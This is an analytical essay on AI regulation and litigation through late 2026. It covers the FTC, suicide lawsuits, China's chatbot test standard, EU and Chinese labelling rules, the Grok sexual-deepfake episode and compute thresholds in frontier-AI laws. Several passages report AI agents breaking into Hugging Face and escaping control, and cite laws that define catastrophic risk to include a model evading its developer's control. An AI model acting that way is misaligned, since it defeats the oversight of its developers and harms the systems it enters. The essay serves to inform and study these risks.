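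Nine months later, the results of the FTC's chatbot study were still pending. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, said they could give legislators evidence on a subject where they had so far relied on anecdotes, and would inform the FTC's own enforcement (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). Meanwhile, the FTC had opened a separate investigation into whether the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and others endanger consumers. It confirmed the investigation on September 30, 2026, about two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins. The agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

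The FTC has clear authority to act when a company lies about its product. It acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one, and against Workado, which had exaggerated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI text. In July 2026 it proposed going much further, by treating developers as probably deceptive if they steer a model's answers toward goals that users don't expect. The lawyer Keith Fentonmiller objected in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that such steering is what the Supreme Court calls editing, which the First Amendment protects. The FTC had faced a similar question in 2004, when it declined to judge whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced."

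That objection is strong against policing the slant of a chatbot's answers, but much weaker against a case about whether a company tested a product before giving it to children, because such a case would not depend on the chatbot's opinions. Ferguson also does not want the agency to have a broad role. He told senators in April 2026 that it must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator," according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*.

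### Lawsuits over deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She argued that Character Technologies' chatbot had encouraged him and failed to intervene when he spoke of killing himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, along with similar cases in three other states, before any court had decided whether they were liable. The terms were undisclosed but included new safety features for users under 18 (Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* follows the case).

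The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. MLex's case summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists claims of strict liability, negligence and wrongful death. For strict liability, the parents have to show that ChatGPT had a defective design or lacked a necessary warning, and that this caused his death, but they don't have to show that OpenAI was careless. For negligence, they have to show that OpenAI was careless and could have foreseen the harm.

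OpenAI's defense is mainly about causation. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's position that the boy had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, had sought help from people around him, and had broken terms of service that forbid asking about self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that the boy had used ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act." The argument about terms of service looks weak to an outsider, since a company should expect a teenager in crisis to ignore them. Causation is harder to answer, because suicide usually has several causes and a jury would have to decide how much the chatbot contributed.

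This may explain why the lawyers for another family stress how healthy their son was. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026 after three months of conversations about philosophy with ChatGPT. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents say he had no history of mental illness, that he asked the chatbot about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that no one was alerted. They want damages, and limits on children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe. Their lawyers announced the suit in October 2026 along with two others, from adults who say that ChatGPT induced psychosis. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another case, in which parents argue that the chatbot in effect practiced medicine without a license when it planned their daughter's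 withdrawal from anti-seizure medication.

The FTC's inquiry could help these families show that the harm was foreseeable. Six days after the settlement order in Garcia's case, a lawyer from the firm that represented her asked the agency for its internal records on AI and harm to children. If regulators had already discussed a danger with the companies, the companies would find it hard to call it unforeseeable.

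State governments have joined the litigation against AI companies, which began with lawsuits over injured teenagers. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in what its attorney general called the first such case led by a state (Fortune, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and, according to the privacy group EPIC, wants the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance. In September it also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October over self-harm and violence. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

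### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco over catastrophic risks from AI. They asked for an order forbidding each company to develop or deploy anything more capable than its best current model.

In a proposed class action against OpenAI in June 2023, mostly about personal data, the plaintiffs had already cited "catastrophic risk to humanity" and asked for a temporary freeze, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. The plaintiffs did not obtain the freeze.

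The new suit rests on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and allows courts to order companies to stop them. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) lists the state policies that the companies allegedly violate: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorized access. The plaintiffs argue that a business cannot keep building a product that it says might kill everyone. Their evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in and company leaders' warnings since 2023.

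To win, the advocacy groups must first show a loss of money or property of their own. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023, so the suit may well meet that requirement. Proving the danger will be harder. Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, but he was talking about the technology as a whole, and a judge would need evidence about the next models from these five companies. The break-ins are better evidence because they actually happened, but they did little damage.

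The case is at its earliest stage, and even a sympathetic judge might hesitate over the remedy. Someone would have to decide whether a model that is better at programming but worse at writing counts as "more capable," and developers outside the suit could continue their work.

The lawsuit relies partly on recent law, although Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* quotes Public Citizen's co-president as saying that it asks the court "to apply existing law." The policy on frontier AI probably comes from the statute on frontier developers that California passed in 2025. The plaintiffs also cite a California law that stops AI developers from defending themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

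### Whether existing law is enough

Timnit Gebru, who had answered the pause letter with her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors, gave an interview two days after company leaders signed the White House accord. She said the leaders were marketing their systems as superintelligent and lobbying for self-regulation to avoid being held "liable through existing laws." *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes her calling this "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. This doesn't necessarily mean she opposes new statutes, since she had called for some in 2023.

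Speed is the best argument for relying on existing law. The Garante issued its order ten days after the data breach, while the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply 28 months after that order. Companies also cannot lobby to weaken the draft of a law that passed years ago. And a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that it would not publish voluntarily.

Existing law is weak against present harms because somebody usually has to be hurt first, know it and be able to prove it. Garcia could sue because she had the record of her son's conversations and a lawyer willing to take the case. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may never find out that a program was involved. Settlements compensate families but leave other companies unsure what the law requires. This is one reason several legislatures have written new chatbot statutes and regulators investigating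 sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok have not relied on old law alone.

Existing law is much less adequate for catastrophic risk. Liability makes companies careful because they expect to pay for the damage they do, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. In a November 2026 securities filing cited in the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic acknowledged that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Court orders can in principle prevent harm before it happens, as the Italian one did. But the Garante could point to specific rules that OpenAI appeared to be breaking, whereas a judge asked to stop the next frontier model has few such rules to apply unless a legislature writes them.

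## Rules on what AI systems may produce and how it is labelled

The Garante's 2023 order was about personal data because no European statute yet dealt with what a chatbot produces. Legislators in several countries have since written statutes on AI output to address generative AI's present harms. China requires companies to test a chatbot's answers before release, and both China and the EU require labels on AI-generated material. A growing number of laws ban sexual deepfakes or regulate chatbots' interactions with children.

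### Testing before release in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023, eleven months before the EU published its AI Act. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt systems that an organization develops or uses only internally. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. In practice this includes almost any public chatbot, and the regulator expects the filing before launch. If the service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the incident. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend the service, and can impose fines under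 older laws such as the Cybersecurity Law.

The Interim Measures leave numerical safety thresholds for models to supporting documents, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains. The current one is a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on November 1, 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. The standard is formally only recommended, but its stated purpose is to support filing, testing and evaluation, so companies seeking approval have good reason to follow it.

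Before collecting training text or images from a source, the company checks a sample, and it must exclude the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy." It checks again after collection. It also compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords for catching forbidden material, which it updates weekly, and writes banks of test questions, which it updates monthly. Testers put random questions from each bank to the model.

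| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Fewest questions drawn | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all listed risks |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values," including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, such as by sex, age or health. The other fourteen range from copyright infringement and defamation to inaccurate medical information. The same test therefore enforces political censorship and protects people from harms any government might want to prevent.

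The third test matters for censorship because it prevents developers from having their models refuse all political questions, which would be the easiest way to avoid political trouble. A model must answer questions on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs." Since the answers must also be free of the listed risks, the developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

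The 90% requirement is less strict than it sounds because it is an average over all the risks. A question bank of the minimum size needs only 50 questions on violence, obscenity and pornography together, or 2.5% of the total. A model could fail all of them and still pass comfortably, although an official reading the results would presumably object. The requirement does apply to the model's raw answers, before any filter, so users should get bad answers less often than testers do.

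It is also unclear how strictly anyone applies the standard. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the more demanding parts are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so the industry probably thought it could meet the numerical requirements. The 31 risks do not include loss of control over AI or help with biological weapons, though a tester could count some requests about weapons as terrorism.

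### Labels in the EU and China

For most AI-generated content, the EU mainly requires disclosure of where it came from. It does not test a chatbot's answers, on politics or anything else, before release. Article 50 of the AI Act has required this disclosure since August 2, 2026, and divides the duties between providers and deployers. The provider of a chatbot must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The provider of a system that generates text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that other software can detect. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must tell viewers that it is one, with a lighter duty for satire and art. Deployers must also disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

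Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle the rest, The Brussels Times reported. More than 180 organizations have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them a recognized way to show compliance. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until December 2 to start marking their output.

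A person who makes a deepfake for private reasons is not a deployer under the Act and has no duty to label it. This exempts many people who make harmful deepfakes, although the tool they use should still add the machine-readable mark.

China's labelling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. A provider must add a label that people can see or hear, such as a caption on an image or a spoken notice in an audio clip, and a second label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. The rules also forbid removing or forging labels.

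The largest difference from Article 50 is that China also gives labelling duties to the platforms where people see the content. A platform must check each upload for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader declares the content AI-generated, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of generation, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Article 50 does not require platforms to make these checks, so in Europe a file can carry a mark without any viewer learning of it.

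### How labels work and how they get lost

Visible labels are the easiest kind to understand and to remove. Anyone can crop a caption out of an image or trim a notice from the start of a video.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. Many large companies use a shared metadata format called Content Credentials, which records how a file was made or edited. A digital signature shows whether anyone has changed the record, but it cannot stop anyone from deleting it. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many platforms strip metadata when they compress an upload, often without intending to hide its origin.

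A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In an image, it consists of pixel changes too small to see. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland published a method for watermarking text. Before the model chooses each word (strictly, each piece of a word), a secret rule based on the preceding word divides the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red," and the software makes green words somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who has the rule can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

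In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a detector finds 140, the text is more than five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. If someone then rewrites half the words, the untouched half still has about 70 green words, but the new half has only about 50, for a total of 120 at best. Ordinary text would reach that score once in every few hundred texts, which is far too often for a school or a newspaper to accuse anyone. Short texts have the same problem because they contain too few words to count.

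Image watermarks are sturdier, but an attacker can often destroy them by adding noise to a picture and having another AI model reconstruct it. People who run an openly available model on their own computers may be able to switch the watermark off. A detected watermark is therefore good evidence that content is AI-generated, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that it is not.

Two tests in 2025, before Article 50 applied, found that AI output was often inadequately labelled. Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. In October, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The EU can now fine providers that fail to mark their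 output, while the Chinese rules address the failure of platforms to label it.

### The 48-hour removal rule

Labels can help against fraud and political fakes, which cause harm only when somebody believes them. They do much less for a woman depicted in a sexual deepfake, who is humiliated even if every viewer knows the image is fake.

The main American federal law on intimate images published without consent is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The law immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish such images of identifiable people, whether real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms that host users' content had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process.

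The victim, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states that she did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice and seek civil penalties.

Civil liberties groups object that platforms will delete lawful material. Two days leave little time to check a request, and the Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith even if the image was legal. The Act gives the person who posted it no right to contest the removal. This is a danger for journalism and consensual adult material. With intimate images of private people, though, wrongly removing an image usually does less damage than a week's delay in removing an illegal one.

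The more serious weakness for victims is that the process starts only after they find the image. The Act also does not regulate the software that made it. Britain's Online Safety Act gives platforms wider duties to limit illegal content. In September, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

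### Grok and the images of January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. It gained an image-editing feature in late December 2025, and users soon found they could use it to undress people in photographs without their consent, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. Typical requests were "put her in a bikini" and "undress her," according to the Slovak news agency SITA's *Brusel skúma možné porušenie pravidiel digitálnych služieb pri ochrane žien a detí*. Most of the people in the images were women and girls.

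The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made roughly 3 million sexualized pictures on X over 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them seemed to show children (Gantert, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's 'Spicy Mode' And Sexual Deepfakes*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, but the estimate was of sexualized images, and some may not meet the legal definition. The estimate works out to about 190 images a minute, including one of an apparent child every 41 seconds. No removal process that depends on victims' requests could have kept up with that rate, and the American one was not yet in force.

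In mid-January, hours after California's attorney general opened an investigation, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, according to Refresher's *Chatbot už nebude odhaľovať ľudí. Musk stopol kontroverznú funkciu svojej aplikácie*. Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualized images of people, even when the user had told it that the subjects did not consent (reported in NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Creation Of Child Sexual*). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's own website.

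Several authorities acted, and the three main cases rest on different kinds of law.

| Authority | Law | Action | Maximum penalty | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | Investigation of X, opened January 12 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | No provisional decision by mid-October |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation of X, opened in late January | 6% of worldwide turnover | Open on December 3 |
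| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | Lawsuits against SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in late November | Penalties and damages set by a court | Newly filed |

Ofcom moved quickly at first, contacting X on January 5 and giving it four days to reply, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. It has since examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users can report it and how X handled the reports. In October Ofcom said it would now decide whether X had broken the law. If it thinks so, it must first publish a provisional view and let X respond, so a fine is still some way off.

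Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that people share on X, but it did not let Ofcom investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. The law firm Katten explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if its users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom still persuaded the company to stop people using the app to make images of real people in revealing clothes, and later to block pornographic images for users in Britain. It got these changes without finding that anyone had broken the law, although the company had an obvious reason to cooperate because it faced a possible fine of 10% of its revenue.

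The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year the "systemic risks" they pose to users and society, and to reduce them. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If she is right, X failed a duty that existed before anyone generated the first image, and the Commission could punish that failure without a new AI law.

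The American states had to act less directly. Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX, alleging that it misled consumers about Grok's safety while promoting a "spicy mode" that could produce nudity. Virginia's attorney general said that states were acting because the federal government had done little. More than a dozen people have also brought private suits, and Baltimore has sued under its own consumer protection ordinance, according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*.

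The company blames users, who it says deliberately broke its terms and worked around its safeguards. It says that it tightened those safeguards promptly and that it screens every prompt and image. It has also sued at least two users. Requests as simple as "undress her" needed no special skill, though some people surely did try hard to defeat the safeguards. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The company reports suspected abuse to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, but according to Dupré, the clearinghouse says that more than 90% of these reports lack the information needed to be useful.

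### The EU's ban on nudification systems

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned selling, putting into service or using in the EU any AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These bans were part of a package of amendments, in force since July, that also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

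Almost any capable image model could produce such pictures without safeguards, so legislators had to specify when a general-purpose tool breaks the law. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes two ways a provider can break it. The first is to offer a system intended to make such images, such as a nudification app. The second is to offer a system whose design makes them a foreseeable and repeatable result, without major technical changes by the user, and which lacks safeguards that reliably prevent them and correct reported misuse. Suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A ban in the terms of service would probably not be enough by itself.

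Grok as it worked in early January would very likely have failed the second test for nude images. It is less clear whether the ban covers the bikini requests, because it concerns intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and a picture of an adult in a bikini may show neither, even if it is degrading. The ban also doesn't cover cartoon-like images. The Commission will take comments on its draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, so it could still clarify what the ban covers.

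Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a missing label. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that national authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and that victims can complain to them or go directly to court. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from reaching such apps. This is a sensible way to pursue small operators with no office in Europe, since they probably depend on larger companies to reach customers.

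Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU that afternoon, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, seemed to be offline. Together the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. After one day it is too soon to call the ban a failure, but the operators had four months' notice.

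Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or only better enforcement of the ones it had. The Digital Services Act was probably enough for Grok on X. But its duties to assess and reduce risks apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so it largely missed small sites that only undress people in photographs. The ban covers those sites. The ban does not replace criminal law against people who make or share the images. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing such deepfakes by June 2027.

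A similar Minnesota law sets penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use of a nudification tool. Gantert reports that xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law.

### Companion chatbots and children

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It addresses the kind of harm that Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's parents had sued over. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots and most video game characters. It is unclear whether the law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which many people use for company although OpenAI sells it for many other purposes.

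The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. It may not offer the chatbot without a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish that procedure and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's suicide prevention office how many referrals it made. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

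Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. This makes part of a case like the Raines' easier, because a family can point to a missing procedure instead of proving that the product was defective. They still have to show that the violation caused the injury, which is the point OpenAI contests most strongly. The duties toward minors also depend on what the operator knows, and a company that never checks ages may know little about which users are minors. Italy's Garante ran into the same problem with ChatGPT in 2023.

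New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion is not human, but it covers users of all ages. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties. China's test standard requires services for minors to let guardians limit how long children use them. In Britain, some chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act, but Ofcom persuaded Grok's makers to stop their companion characters, including Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with users there.

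## How laws decide which models could cause a catastrophe

Legislators wrote the laws on deepfakes and companion chatbots after people had suffered harm. When they write a law against a disaster that has not happened, they have no past victims to learn from, so they have to identify in advance the models and companies that might cause one. The EU, three American states and South Korea use some or all of four tests: the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue, a list of dangers, and the number of casualties or dollars of damage that makes an event a catastrophe.

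Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

### The numbers in five laws

| Law | Training compute | Developer's yearly revenue | Deaths or serious injuries | Property damage |
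|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | No test | No number | No number |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
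| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | No test | No number | No number |

In the EU, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities." Under Article 51, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *AI Act*, regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it finds that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to Prighter's copy of the article.

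California's SB 53 applies to "foundation models," another term for general-purpose models. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." This count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Any company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and has a few duties, but most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer," whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

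New York passed a law quite different from California's in 2025, then replaced it. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's numbers and nearly all of its definitions. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois used the same numbers in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

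South Korea's AI law took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold for "high-performance AI" at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP. A model must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Those two conditions leave the government considerable discretion.

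### What counts as a catastrophe

The three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
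- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Fifty casualties is a low threshold for a catastrophe, far below the tenth of the world's population that Grey and Segerie use. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required more than 100 casualties, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and an early version of New York's bill required at least 100. The $1 billion threshold is twice the figure in California's vetoed SB 1047. These numbers look more like the result of bargaining than of calculation.

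The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up case by case. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 homes, the total would be above 50, but each death would be a separate incident, and suicide is not on the list of dangers. The millions of images that Grok produced are also excluded. These statutes therefore leave nearly all present harms to other laws.

The definition has a less obvious gap for cyberattacks. It covers one only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a $2 billion attack in which a criminal directed the model at every step might not count. The escape and attacks by the agents that broke into Hugging Face fit two items on the list, but the damage was far below $1 billion. A regulator could still treat the break-in as evidence that a larger incident is foreseeable.

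The states also exclude information that anyone could find elsewhere in "a substantially similar form." A model that repeats a textbook's account of nerve agents would not count, but one that guides a novice through each step and corrects his mistakes probably would, because no textbook does that. In New York, a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

The EU defines systemic risk more broadly than California defines catastrophic risk, with no such list or number. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to have "a significant impact on the Union market." Article 3(65) of the AI Act also mentions effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A model that discriminated against people on a huge scale might therefore pose a systemic risk in Europe without posing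 a catastrophic risk in California. This breadth makes it harder for developers to know which risks they have to look for.

### How to estimate training compute

A common formula for estimating the number of operations used to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The parameters are mostly the network's adjustable weights, and tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the network uses about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

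Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The training compute for Meta's model was almost four times the EU's threshold but less than two-fifths of the American and Korean one. Austria's regulator arrived at the same compute figure, according to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations with a model of this size.

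The Commission's guidelines also let a developer estimate training compute from its hardware. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second, so the company would cross the EU's threshold after about two weeks of training and the American threshold after nearly five months.

### How many models are over each line

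By the end of 2026, probably about 75 to 80 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and about 25 to 30 of those with more than 10^26. These figures are forecasts from early 2025 rather than counts, because many developers do not disclose their training compute.

The best actual count is older and comes from the research group Epoch AI, which identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 among releases up to mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Only two had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI considered anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible for Claude Opus 4, so it may have been below 10^26.

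*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 12 to 38. Its growth rates for the lower threshold imply about 77 models by then and 165 two years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 under more cautious assumptions about investment to 80 under more aggressive ones. It counted only notable models and did not count variants of the same model separately, so a regulator might find more.

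Far fewer companies are involved. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight.

### Why legislators chose compute and revenue

A developer has to choose a model's size and the number of chips before training starts, so it can work out how much compute it will use before there is a model to test. California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough compute, so a company can have duties before its model is finished.

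Compute is also a useful proxy for ability, according to Epoch AI, because models trained with more of it generally do better on benchmarks. The relationship is loose, but a legislature only needs a rough way to separate models that deserve attention from the thousands that do not.

Compute is also expensive. One argument for SB 53 in a California Legislature analysis was that companies training at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. A university laboratory or a startup building a product on someone else's model will not reach 10^26 operations by accident. Modifying a large model doesn't usually bring a small firm under these laws either. California's law covers a company only if it has used the required computing power itself or intends to. In the EU, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original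 training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. These rules spare small firms, but they also leave out people who strip the safeguards from an openly available model, which can be done with far less compute.

The revenue test protects young companies that do train frontier models. But a company's revenue can be much smaller than its resources. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the world's most capable models and have only the lighter duties. A company whose sales rose sharply in January would also not count as large until the following year.

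### Where compute is a poor guide

The compute needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better training methods. If that amount halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in three years. A company could then build the equivalent model without being a frontier developer in any of the three states. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient model below a threshold can be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it.

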